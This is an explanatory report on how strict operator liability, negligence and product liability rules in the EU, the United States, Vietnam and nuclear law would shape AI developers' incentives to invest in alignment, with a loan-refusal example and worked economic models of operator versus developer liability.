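# Strict operator liability and AI developers' incentives to invest in alignment

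## Who can be made to pay when an AI system causes harm

Under strict operator liability, a business that uses an AI system must compensate anyone the system harms, however careful the business was. No country appears to have such a rule for AI in general. Similar rules cover other activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives, and in 2020 the European Parliament asked for a version covering high-risk AI.

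Strict operator liability does not apply to the developer, the company that trained and supplied the model. Developers can usually do more than their customers to change how a model behaves, so the rule's effect on safety depends largely on whether they end up bearing the cost. Writers on the subject fall roughly into four camps: those who would make the operator pay, those who would make the developer pay, those who would make only careless parties pay, and those who would keep liability small to avoid slowing the technology.

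### A refused loan

Suppose a lender buys a credit-scoring model and lets it decide on loan applications. A woman applies for a loan to pay off an older debt with a higher interest rate. The model misreads gaps in her employment record and gives her a low score, and a clerk approves the refusal without opening her file. She keeps paying the higher rate, which costs her an extra 3,000 euros.

She is the injured person. The lender is the operator, since it uses the system in its own business and profits from it. The AI Act, the EU's main regulation of AI, calls such a business the deployer. The company that trained the model is the developer, which the Act calls the provider. The lender, and perhaps the developer too, has an insurer that covers damages up to some limit in return for a premium. Supervision is the operator's check of the system's output before acting on it, which the clerk would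 have done here by looking at the file, but did not.

Under strict liability on the operator, the woman would have to prove her loss and show that the lender's automated refusal caused it. If she did, the lender or its insurer would pay, even if the lender had picked a reputable model and trained its staff well. Loans show a remaining difficulty more clearly than car crashes do, because a lender owes nobody a loan and does not wrong a borrower by correctly turning her down when she could not have repaid. A court would therefore need some idea of the right decision before it could call the refusal a harm. The woman may then still have to argue over whether the model erred, which strict liability ought to spare her.

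Under negligence, or fault-based liability, she has to prove more. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarises American negligence law as generally requiring a duty, a breach of that duty, factual causation, a legally sufficient connection to the injury, and damages. She could sue the lender for letting a clerk approve refusals without checking them, or the developer for selling a scoring model it had never tested on people with broken work histories. Whoever failed to take reasonable care pays. If both took reasonable care and the model failed anyway, she bears the 3,000 euro loss herself.

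Under product liability, the producer is liable, which here means the developer. Someone harmed by a model would have to prove that it was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. This duty is narrower than full strict liability because a model can cause a loss without being defective. In the United States, product liability is a mixture of standards, some strict and some close to negligence, that varies from state to state (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*).

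Sometimes both companies are liable. Suppose the woman is owed 3,000 euros, and a court puts 70 per cent of the fault on the lender and 30 per cent on the developer. Under proportionate liability the lender owes her 2,100 euros and the developer 900, and if the lender is bankrupt she does not get the 2,100. Under joint and several liability she can collect all 3,000 from either company. The company that paid her then has recourse, a right to recover the other's share.

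### What a developer can spend on safety

Alignment investment is a developer's spending to make a model behave as intended. It has several parts. Safety training changes the model itself, for example by penalising unwanted outputs during further training. Testing means running the model before release on cases chosen to make it fail, such as job applicants with unusual work histories. Interpretability research examines the computations inside the model to find out why it produces a given output. Monitoring means tracking the model in use so that the developer can notice and repair failures. Restrained release means delaying, narrowing or cancelling a launch.

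A liability rule may encourage some kinds of alignment work more than others. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. A negligence rule should therefore give the most reward to work that outsiders can recognise and compare with what competitors do, which favours standard tests over an interpretability method that nobody else has tried. Strict liability on the developer would reward anything that reduces the number of harmful outputs, whether or not a judge could recognise it as care.

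Testing and interpretability work produces records that can help the developer fix the model and help a claimant win in court. A developer that holds back a release gives up sales. If only operators pay damages, the developer gains from holding back only where customers would otherwise have avoided the model or demanded a discount.

### European law in December 2026

The European Union has a no-fault liability rule that names AI and will soon take effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), numbered 2024/2853 and usually known as the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive. It covers products that reach the market or go into service after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it in May. Products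 already on the market stay under the 1985 rules. An AI model among them can come under the new rules later, because a substantial modification, whether through an update or the system's own continuous learning, counts as a new release.

Software is a product under the directive, even when the customer accesses it only through the cloud. According to the preamble, the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, as many AI developers are, its importer and authorised representative are also liable.

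An operator can also become a manufacturer, either by putting its own name on the product or by substantially modifying it outside the original manufacturer's control and then putting it into service. A lender that retrained a general-purpose model to score borrowers might well qualify, provided the change created a new hazard or raised the risk in a way that the developer's first risk assessment had not foreseen. The modifier avoids liability if it proves that the defect was in a part it did not modify, and the original developer remains liable for defects that were there from the start. Chambers therefore slightly overstates the effect in saying that such a deployer shifts the legal risk from the original developer onto itself.

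The European Parliament and Council went well beyond the 1985 text in their rules on evidence. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as long as the disclosure is proportionate and trade secrets are protected. This can include documents that the defendant has to compile. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant does not comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

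Another presumption matters more for AI. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm. One example in the preamble is a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining how an AI system works internally. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

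A developer's most important defence is that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. If it proves this, it owes nothing. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance. The relevant period can extend past release, because it includes the time during which the manufacturer still controls the product, for example through its ability to send updates. It is hard to predict how courts will apply this defence to models whose makers often cannot explain a particular output. The preamble supports holding the developer liable, since it states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

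Neither a contract nor a national law, such as a cap on damages, can limit or exclude liability to the injured person. Businesses have more freedom to allocate liability among themselves. Where two companies are liable for the same damage, the European Parliament and Council make them jointly and severally liable and leave recourse between them largely to national law. They also expressly allow a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product to waive recourse against that firm.

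The directive does not help the woman with the 3,000 euros. It compensates death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner does not use professionally. Neither pure economic loss (money lost without injury to a person or damage to a thing) nor discrimination triggers liability by itself. If the refusal had made her ill, she might have a claim, but she would still have to show that a scoring model lacked the safety that the public is entitled to expect.

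ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money, and JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses its agent causes. The refused borrower has to rely on contract, national negligence and discrimination law, or the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The directive does not affect those claims. Nor does it affect national liability rules based on something other than a defect, which seems to leave a member state free to introduce its own strict operator liability.

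The directive works through national statutes, and many are late. With fewer than four months until the deadline, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith, counted three member states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft legislation. France had published no text, and they found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Januschewsky (2026), in the Austrian blog article *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on 8 October, and that the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December.

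The national versions will also differ. Lanphear and colleagues note that Finland will continue to exclude the defence of undiscoverable defects. Finland and Sweden have also dropped the word "excessive" from the requirement that a claimant face excessive difficulties before a court eases her burden of proof. It is doubtful whether the directive permits this.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have mattered more for losses like the borrower's. It would have kept fault as the basis of liability, but courts would have presumed fault and causation under certain conditions, and the parties would have had to disclose evidence to each other, as lawyers at Covington explain on the firm's blog Inside Privacy. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its campaign to simplify EU law. A European Parliament study published the same year argued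 instead for strict liability for high-risk systems.

The dispute has since revived. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October 2026 on a plenary debate in which Socialist and Green members called for a new liability act and a leading centre-right member answered that the AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the new act to cover the testing and development of AI. That would fill a gap in the product directive, under which a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. A model that does damage during a developer's own tests may therefore fall outside the directive.

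### American law in December 2026

In the United States, most accident liability falls under tort law, the judge-made law of civil wrongs, which varies by state. Negligence is the default standard. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, a developer whose system causes physical harm or property damage may already have to pay if it was careless in building, storing or releasing the system. They thought it conceivable that courts would class frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity and impose strict liability. But courts rarely add activities to that category, and they typically decline to apply it to manufacturers once the dangerous object has left their hands. As of May 2024, when the paper was written, there was little case law on whether software is a product, and the most common answer was no unless the software was part of a physical thing. Courts may have changed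 their approach since. The larger obstacle for the refused borrower is that the general duty of care covers physical harm and property damage, with only limited duties for other kinds of injury.

A Colorado statute fits her case better. SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, governs automated systems that materially influence "consequential decisions" about consumers. It covers financial services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law replaces an earlier AI act that the state's attorney general, after a federal lawsuit, had said he would not enforce that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

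The provision on fault applies when someone brings a discrimination claim under the state's existing law over a decision that such a system influenced. The court then apportions fault between the developer and the deployer. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system for its intended purpose, and the statute creates no joint and several liability beyond what existing law provides, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*. The statute also voids any contract term that promises to cover a party's losses from its own discriminatory acts (an indemnity). In the example, a developer found 30 per cent at fault could not use its terms of service to shift that share to the lender.

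If the borrower's low score had nothing to do with race, sex or another protected trait, she has no discrimination claim, and there is no fault to divide. She cannot sue under the act itself in any case, because only the attorney general enforces it (Holland & Knight, 2026). However, a deployer must explain an adverse decision within 30 days and give her a simple way to find out the system's name, version and developer, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Lenders that already send the notices required by federal credit law need not duplicate them.

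Dividing fault by percentages also depends on how people assign blame when a machine is involved. Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 American participants, acting as mock jurors, descriptions of accidents involving generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping and a loss of data. At first the participants could assign fault to the AI system, and 36 per cent did. The researchers then told them that the system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, depending on the measure, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user instead of all going to the company deploying the system.

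Victims generally recover less when they bear more of the fault, so this is a weakness in any rule based on comparing fault. The researchers did not test how jurors would split blame between a deployer and a separate developer, because the two companies can settle that by contract.

At the federal level there are only proposals. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*.

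Strict operator liability would not by itself make the developer pay. Suppose the lender has to pay the woman her 3,000 euros whether or not it was careless. The European directive gives no right of recourse to a business that merely uses a product. The lender could at best step into the woman's own rights where national law allows it, and those rights do not cover lost money. It could ask the developer for an indemnity, if the developer will sign one, or insist on a lower price. It could also switch to another model, if it can tell which one makes fewer mistakes. Otherwise the lender bears the loss, perhaps partly through its insurance premium, and the developer pays nothing.

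## The case for making the operator pay

Someone harmed by an AI system usually knows which business used it but rarely knows who trained the model. For this reason, advocates of operator liability want the business to compensate the victim first and settle with its supplier afterwards. They also point out that the business chose the system, decides how far to trust its output and profits from it. Legal advocates say more about compensating victims than about how developers will respond. The claim that developers will also invest more in safety rests mainly on an economic argument about prices.

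### The European Parliament's draft regulation

The most detailed legislative version of strict operator liability is the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution with a full draft regulation attached. Parliament adopted it by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Parliament could only ask the European Commission to propose such a law, and the Commission proposed the fault-based AI Liability Directive instead.

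Parliament compared the operator of an AI system to a car owner, who also controls a risk to other people. It added that victims often have no contract with the operator, may not know that an AI system was involved, and would struggle to prove that anyone was careless.

Under the draft, the operator of a high-risk system would be strictly liable for the harm it causes and could not avoid liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The only general excuse would be force majeure, an extraordinary event beyond anyone's control, although a victim who contributed to the harm would receive less. The Commission would keep an exhaustive list of high-risk systems. For all other systems, the operator would be liable only if at fault, but it would have to prove that it was not at fault by showing that it chose a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed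 the updates.

"Operator" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary use. The lender that refused a loan in the earlier example would be a frontend operator, a business that has some control over the risk and benefits from the system's operation. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support. A developer that hosts a model and keeps updating it fits that description well, and Parliament recognised that such a company could have more control over the risk than its customer.

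The draft therefore covered some developers, but it excluded any backend operator that already counted as a producer under product liability law. This exception was fairly narrow in 2020 because it was doubtful whether software was a product. Now that the revised Product Liability Directive treats AI providers as manufacturers, it would probably exempt most developers from the strict rule but not their customers.

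If a system had several operators, they would be jointly and severally liable and could recover from each other in proportion to their control over the risk. If one could not pay, the rest would cover its share. An operator could also sue the producer of a defective system under product liability law.

Parliament capped compensation at 2 million euros for death or injury and 1 million for damage to property or for significant immaterial harm that leads to a verifiable economic loss. Each cap applies to the combined claims of everyone harmed by one operation of the system. If a system injured ten people at once and each was owed 500,000 euros, they would share 2 million and get 200,000 each. The operators would pay for two fifths of the harm and have little reason to spend money preventing the rest. Frontend operators would also have to carry liability insurance up to these amounts.

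The refused borrower might do better under this draft than under the product directive, because the draft covers some economic losses. She would still need to show that she had suffered considerable harm, and credit scoring would have to be on the draft's list of high-risk systems. It is unclear whether credit scoring would have been listed. The draft defines high risk by harm that is random and exceeds what people can reasonably expect, and its main example is a system that endangers strangers on a public square. Both fit a delivery robot better than a scoring model, although the preamble mentions biased credit decisions as a severe harm.

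### Vietnam's operator rule

Vietnam has since enacted something close to strict operator liability for high-risk systems. The law took effect on 1 March 2026, according to VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a translation from the government's news service. Under Article 29, as translated by LuatVietnam (2025), the deployer must compensate the victim when a high-risk system causes damage despite being managed and used according to the rules. The deployer is exempt if the victim intentionally caused all of the damage, or if it resulted from force majeure or an emergency. An earlier draft would have made both providers and deployers pay without fault, VietNamNet reported.

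The deployer can get its money back from the provider or developer only if they have agreed to that. Conventus Law's *Companies developing and using AI in Vietnam* gives the example of a bank that uses a foreign company's credit-scoring system. The bank may well count as a deployer. If the system is high-risk, a borrower who was wrongly refused a loan could claim compensation from the bank. Under Article 29, the developer would then owe the bank only what their contract provides, which could be nothing.

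The law also gives providers a commercial reason to choose a lower risk class for their systems where they can. Providers classify their own systems, subject to an official list and to inspections, and deployers inherit the classification. A provider that classifies a system as high-risk therefore exposes its own customers to strict liability. The law has been in force for only nine months, too short a time to judge how developers respond.

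### A single operator

Andrea Bertolini, an Italian professor of private law, wrote the European Parliament study that called for strict liability, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025). He keeps the core of the 2020 draft, including force majeure as the main defence, but would drop the caps. He argues that 2 million euros is far more than the damage a smart-home device is likely to cause and far too little for a driverless car that injures several people. He also criticises the draft's use of joint liability when nobody can tell who caused the harm.

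Lawyers usually defend joint liability with a story about two hunters. Both fire at the same moment with the same type of gun, one bullet kills a third hunter, and nobody can tell who fired it. Both men did the same dangerous thing and either could have caused the death, so it seems fair to make both liable.

The cause of an accident with AI is often harder to identify. Bertolini imagines a driver who has lost both arms, steers with a bionic prosthesis, and dies when the car leaves the road. The driver may have made a mistake, or the prosthesis may have misread his nerve signals, perhaps because a technician serviced it badly or because he missed an appointment. Some of these explanations can be true together, while others rule each other out. Bertolini compares this to not knowing whether the hunter had been shot, attacked by a wolf or struck by a falling branch.

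Joint liability settles how a victim collects from parties who are each at least partly responsible, but not who those parties are. If maintenance had nothing to do with the crash, the maintenance company owes nothing, so the victim must still prove what happened or sue everyone involved. A legislature could instead make every operator liable merely for being an operator. Bertolini objects that each operator would then insure against all accidents with the system, including those it could not prevent, and that the extra premiums would be wasted.

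He prefers what he calls a one-stop shop, where the victim claims only from the last business in contact with her that used the AI system to provide a product or service. She can then be paid before anyone finds out why the system failed.

In Bertolini's preferred version, the operator can be either the provider or the deployer, as the AI Act defines them, each liable within its own activity. Someone harmed while using an AI product sold under the provider's name would claim from the provider, while the refused borrower would claim from the lender, because the lender was using the system in its own business. For developers that sell directly to the public, his rule is therefore a form of developer liability. He also allows that the provider and deployer might be jointly liable, as extra protection for victims, though this fits poorly with his criticism of the 2020 draft.

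Developers are affected most by what happens after the operator has paid. Bertolini wants the law to state expressly that the operator may sue other companies along the value chain. A borrower who has lost 3,000 euros will not hire experts to examine a scoring model, but a lender that has paid 2,000 such borrowers has lost 6 million euros, can show a pattern of errors, and probably employs people who understand the system. The lender could bring one large claim against the developer, demand a lower price, or switch to a competitor's model.

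The operator's other option is to buy insurance and add the premium to its prices. How much it can add depends on how easily its customers can go elsewhere. This shifts part of the cost to borrowers and away from the developer. A lender would still gain from using a safer model, though, because it could keep the saving or undercut its rivals.

Bertolini seems too optimistic in thinking that existing law, including the revised product directive, would mostly suffice for operators seeking compensation from developers. The directive wouldn't help a lender whose borrowers have lost only money. Even for physical injuries, the operator would pay for every accident, while the developer would pay only when the operator could prove a defect, unless their contract gave the operator more.

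This is less of a problem for Bertolini than for someone who mainly wants safer models, because the purpose of his rule is compensation. He argues that product liability has had no measurable effect on how much producers invest in safety, and that reputation and safety regulation matter more. He does expect safer systems to be more competitive, but says only that markets will "ideally" favour them. His study makes a serious case for strict operator liability but offers little evidence that the rule would increase alignment investment.

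### How the cost could reach the developer

Economists have a more direct argument. An operator that must pay for the harm a model causes will take more care in deciding where to use it and how closely to supervise it. The operator will also compare models by their price plus the damages it expects to pay when using them, so it will pay more for a model that causes less harm. If a developer can make its model safer for less than the extra revenue this brings, it should do so, and no court has to examine how it trained the model.

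Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, set out the conditions under which this works. Their examples are lawnmowers that fling stones at neighbours, cars and guns, but the logic carries over to a business that uses a risky product. Let x be what the manufacturer spends on the safety of each unit, y what the user spends on taking care, π(x, y) the probability of an accident, and d the damage to a third party. The cost of each unit to society is

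x + y + π(x, y)d.

A user who is liable for all the damage pays the price of the product, the cost of care y, and the expected damage π(x, y)d. If safety is the only cost of production, competition pushes the price down to x. The user's cost then equals society's, so the user will choose the product and level of care that minimize it. Users also buy the right amount, because they pay the full cost of each unit. In this model, there is no reason to make the manufacturer liable.

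The result changes when the operator cannot pay for all the damage. Suppose an accident would cause $10 million of damage and the operator has only $4 million. A safety measure that lowers the probability of an accident by one percentage point is worth $100,000 to society but only $40,000 to the operator. If the measure costs $80,000, the operator will not pay for it.

Hay and Spier would make the user pay as much as it can and the manufacturer pay the rest, which here is $6 million. The safety measure is then worth $40,000 to the operator and $60,000 to the developer, together more than it costs. They prove that this is the best strict liability rule when all users are alike, although users still take too little care because they can't pay for all the harm they cause.

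Making the manufacturer cover harm that users cannot pay for can be a bad rule when users differ. In one example, a product costs $10 to make. Harmless buyers make up 99 per cent of the market and value it at $12.99. The other 1 per cent value it at $310.01 and cause $300 of harm each, which they cannot pay for. If the manufacturer owes nothing, the price is $10 and everyone buys. If it must cover the harm, the average cost rises to $13, which is more than the harmless buyers will pay, so they leave. The price then rises to $310, and only the dangerous buyers remain. A developer that had to cover the accidents of its least solvent customters might similarly drive away careful ones, unless it could tell them apart and charge them different prices.

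Hay and Spier hold the user liable first because, in their model, the user can see how safe the product is, while the manufacturer cannot see or control how the user behaves. This holds for lawnmowers but is less true of an AI model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer may be able to watch for misuse, limit what the model does or cut a customer off.

Suppose 50 operators use the same model, and each expects to pay $1 million this year for harm the model causes. The developer could halve the harm with a $15 million safety programme. Models go out of date quickly, so assume the benefit lasts only a year. The programme would save the operators $25 million in total, or $0.5 million each. If the developer raised its price by $0.4 million per operator, it would take in $20 million and make $5 million after paying for the programme. Each operator would still be $0.1 million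 better off. The developer would therefore have a financial reason to run the programme even though nobody could sue it for the harm.

This example assumes that operators can observe safety, pay the damages they owe, and bargain over the price, and that victims claim damages. The programme costs 60 per cent of what it saves, so it goes ahead only if operators are willing to pay at least 60 per cent of the saving.

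If operators think the programme has only an even chance of working as the developer claims, they will offer at most $12.5 million, and the programme will not go ahead. The result is the same if half the harm never leads to a legal claim, or if operators have assets to cover only half the damages. Smaller problems can also add up. If operators discount the developer's claims by a fifth, a fifth of the harm never leads to a legal claim, and operators can pay only four fifths of the remaining damages, the programme is worth $12.8 million to them.

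Bargaining can fail even when operators are solvent and well informed. If the developer sells everyone the same model, each operator benefits from an improvement whether or not it helps pay for it. If 21 of the 50 operators refuse to pay extra, the other 29 will offer at most $14.5 million. The developer can get around this by selling the safer model as a separate, more expensive version or by raising the price for everyone, but not while existing contracts fix both the price and the model.

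Even if all of these assumptions hold, operator liability need not increase alignment investment. Suppose each operator can cut its expected harm from $1 million to $0.4 million by spending $0.2 million on closer supervision. The developer's programme would save each operator only another $0.2 million, or $10 million in total, which is less than the programme costs. The operators would hire more people to check the model's output, and the developer would leave the model as it was. In this example, that outcome costs society the least, at $30 million in supervision and remaining harm, compared with $40 million for the programme alone and $35 million for both. Supporters of operator liability can fairly count this as a success, unless they wanted the rule mainly to make models themselves safer.

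### What disciplines nuclear suppliers

Nuclear power is the best-known industry in which the operator pays and its suppliers mostly do not. Almost all legal systems make the plant's operator exclusively liable to third parties, according to *Channelling of Nuclear Third Party Liability towards the Operator*. The World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* says that all claims go to the operator whatever the cause of the accident, which protects the companies that built or supplied the plant. Under the main treaties, the Paris and Vienna conventions, the operator can recover from a supplier only if their contract expressly allows it, except in cases of intentional damage. Vietnam's rule for AI is close to this.

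The United States reaches a similar result in another way. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a supplier may be liable in principle, but the operator bears the cost. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Liability* calls this economic channelling. Suppliers may still face some legal risk. Thomas and Heffron (2012), in *Third Party Nuclear Liability*, treat liability as important to every firm in the British supply chain, from decommissioning contractors to reactor suppliers.

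Suppliers nevertheless have reasons to build safe plants, one of which is that their customers watch them closely. The World Nuclear Association points out that an operator typically takes part in building its plant over four or five years, unlike someone who buys a car or a television. It can inspect the work as it proceeds. It would also care about the reactor's quality even if it were not liable to the neighbours, because a serious accident would destroy a very expensive plant. A lender that rents a scoring model over the internet is much more like the television buyer. It has little say in how the developer builds the model, and it may lose only a customer when the model wrongly refuses an applicant.

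Regulation is the other main reason. *The Nuclear Liability Subsidy* (2009) describes separate conventions, including one on nuclear safety, that aim to prevent accidents. National regulators license plants and review their designs, which restricts what suppliers can sell. Their customers' liability has therefore never been nuclear suppliers' only incentive to be careful, and it is hard to tell how much that liability adds.

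Critics think the suppliers' exemption does harm. *Nuclear industry's liability limits must be lifted* reports on a study of nuclear liability that Greenpeace published after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Japanese law made the operator's liability unlimited, but the damage far exceeded what the operator could pay, and the rest could not be recovered from the exempt suppliers. In Hay and Spier's model, the manufacturer should cover such a shortfall. The study also describes supply chains so complex that outsiders often cannot tell who is ultimately responsible for a faulty part. However, Greenpeace campaigns against nuclear power, and the reported findings concern compensation and unclear responsibility, not whether exempt suppliers built less safe parts.

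The nuclear example is better evidence for having a single payer than for choosing the operator. Channelling liability to one party means that victims don't have to work out who caused an accident. Insurers can also commit more money when they don't have to cover several companies for the same disaster, and the state backs them for the largest losses. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes these arrangements and warns that they may not work well for AI, partly because people may disagree about what counts as an insurable AI incident. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) also uses nuclear law as its model. It proposes strict, exclusive and capped liability for AI catastrophes, but would place it on the developer of the frontier model.

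## The case for making the developer pay

Operator liability rewards a developer for improving its model only if customers can tell that the model has improved. Hay and Spier assumed that customers could. Advocates of developer liability doubt that AI customers can, because they see little of how a developer trains and tests its models. Some also argue that building the most powerful models is so dangerous that the developer should pay for any harm, whatever precautions it took.

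### When buyers cannot see accuracy

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares the two rules in a mathematical model. The operator is an expert who chooses between a safe option and a risky one, such as an architect choosing between a proven design and a new one. The new design earns her more, but if it is unsafe, someone else gets hurt. Before choosing, she can buy an AI system's advice on whether the new design is safe.

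The system's accuracy, p, is the probability that its advice is reliable. Reliable advice is always correct. Otherwise the system has hallucinated, producing something plausible but unfounded, and its advice is no better than a coin toss. The architect can pay to check the advice. A check never flags reliable advice, but it catches only some hallucinations. If she finds one, she ignores the advice and normally goes back to the proven design.

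The developer moves first. Starting from a baseline accuracy, p₀, that everyone knows, it decides how much to spend on improving accuracy and sets a price. The architect sees the price but not the spending, so she has to guess the accuracy before she decides whether to buy, whether to check and which design to use.

If the architect is liable, she bears the whole cost of an accident and therefore checks exactly when checking is worth its cost to society. But the developer invests nothing. Suppose she expected an accuracy of 0.8 and paid a price to match. The developer would receive that price whatever it delivered, so it would save its money and deliver the baseline. It can't prove its quality by charging more, since a developer that had invested nothing could charge the same. The architect foresees this and pays only for the baseline.

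If the developer is liable, it pays whenever the architect follows the system's advice and someone gets hurt. The developer therefore saves money with every accident it prevents, even though the architect cannot see what precautions it has taken. But she has less reason to check the advice, because she risks only her reputation.

If buyers could observe accuracy, operator liability would be fully efficient, as in Hay and Spier's model. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is therefore about the factual question of whether customers can judge how safe an AI model is before paying for it.

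When accuracy is hidden, operator liability can outperform developer liability only by getting operators to check the system's advice. De Chiara and colleagues prove that developer liability is always better once the baseline accuracy is high enough, because checking is no longer worth the effort and only a liable developer has a reason to improve the system further. The best rule may therefore change as the technology improves. If an activity is safe enough that the architect would go ahead without any advice, developer liability is better at every level of accuracy, because she would follow favourable advice unchecked under either rule.

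### A worked example

The economists illustrate their results with invented numbers. The new design is worth V = 4 to the architect. With probability q = 0.3 it is unsafe, in which case it causes H = 20 of harm to others and d = 4 of damage to her reputation. Without advice, she would expect to lose 3.2 by choosing it (4 − 0.3 × (20 + 4) = −3.2), so she would use the proven design. A check costs k = 0.2 and finds a hallucination with probability m = 0.8. Raising accuracy by Δp costs the developer c[Δp(1 + p₀)]²/2, where c = 10, so the same improvement costs more when baseline accuracy p₀ is higher.

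Someone gets hurt only if the design is unsafe, the system hallucinates, and the coin toss favours the design. If the architect doesn't check, the probability of this is q(1 − p)/2. If she does, she must also miss the hallucination for anyone to get hurt, so the probability falls to q(1 − p)(1 − m)/2.

If baseline accuracy is 0.6 and the architect is liable, there is still a 9.7 per cent chance that the design is unsafe after favourable advice. Going ahead unchecked is worth 1.68 to her and checking first is worth 2.30, so she checks. The probability of harm is then 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2/2, or 1.2 per cent. She uses the new design 46 per cent of the time, which is worth 1.84 on average. Subtracting 0.29 for expected harm and lost reputation and 0.12 for checking leaves a joint profit of about 1.43 for her and the developer. Because they compensate victims in full, this profit also measures the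 benefit to society.

If the developer is liable, each percentage point of accuracy saves it 0.03 in expected damages. It invests until another point would cost that much, which raises accuracy from 0.6 to about 0.72. The architect stops checking. Although the system is more accurate, the probability of harm is 0.3 × 0.28/2, or 4.2 per cent, and joint profit falls to 1.38.

At a baseline of 0.9 the architect would not check even if she were liable, and the developer's investment makes the difference.

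| Baseline accuracy | Who pays | Final accuracy | Does the operator check? | Probability of harm | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Operator | 0.60 | Yes | 1.2% | 1.43 |
| 0.6 | Developer | 0.72 | No | 4.2% | 1.38 |
| 0.9 | Operator | 0.90 | No | 1.5% | 2.36 |
| 0.9 | Developer | 0.98 | No | 0.25% | 2.60 |

Developer liability becomes the more profitable rule at a baseline of about 0.65, but it becomes the safer rule only at a much higher baseline. At 0.7, switching from operator to developer liability raises joint profit from 1.74 to 1.78 and the probability of harm from 0.9 to 2.9 per cent. This is an improvement in the model because more new designs go ahead and victims receive full compensation. Anyone who doubts that money makes up for a serious injury would want operators to keep checking at baselines above 0.65.

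A liable architect stops checking once accuracy reaches about 0.894, so a tiny improvement at that point raises the probability of harm from 0.3 to 1.6 per cent. Someone looking only at accident figures might conclude that the system had become worse.

The advantage of operator liability at 0.6 also depends on good checks. If a check found 70 per cent of hallucinations instead of 80, joint profit under operator liability would fall to 1.36, below the 1.38 from developer liability. On the other hand, if the architect could see the system's accuracy, operator liability would produce both checking and an accuracy of 0.72. Harm would fall to 0.8 per cent and joint profit would rise to 1.61. With no liability, nobody would check or invest, harm would occur 6 per cent of the time, and joint profit would be 1.04.

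### Dividing the liability

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a conditional rule, under which the operator pays if it did not check and the developer pays if it did. With the same numbers and a baseline of 0.6, this rule can be better than either simple rule. If a court can establish what the check found, the architect checks and abandons the new design whenever she finds a hallucination. Joint profit is 1.49 and the probability of harm is 1.1 per cent. But the developer raises accuracy only to 0.62, because it expects the architect to catch most of its mistakes.

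The rule works badly if a court can establish only that she checked, because she then checks to escape liability and uses the new design whatever she finds. Joint profit drops to 1.25. A lender, for example, could easily log that a clerk had opened an applicant's file, but would find it harder to show what the clerk concluded from it. The economists acknowledge that such proof may be unavailable or too expensive.

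The law could also give each party a fixed share of the damages. The economists expect this to bring some of the benefits of both rules, since a larger operator share encourages checks and a larger developer share encourages investment. But by their numbers, it can also combine the drawbacks. If the architect pays half, checking is still not worth her while, and the developer has only half as much reason to invest. Harm occurs 5.1 per cent of the time and joint profit is 1.25, worse than if either party paid everything. If she pays 70 per cent, she does check, and joint profit is 1.45. A legislature that split liability evenly as a compromise might therefore get less safety than if it had made either party pay in full.

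### What the model leaves out

The prediction that a developer facing no liability invests nothing is too extreme to take literally. The developer in the model sells only once, so it has no reputation to protect and no repeat customers to lose. Real developers do work on reducing hallucinations, and buyers learn something from public tests and experience. The prediction is more plausible for kinds of safety that buyers rarely see, such as how an AI system behaves in unusual situations.

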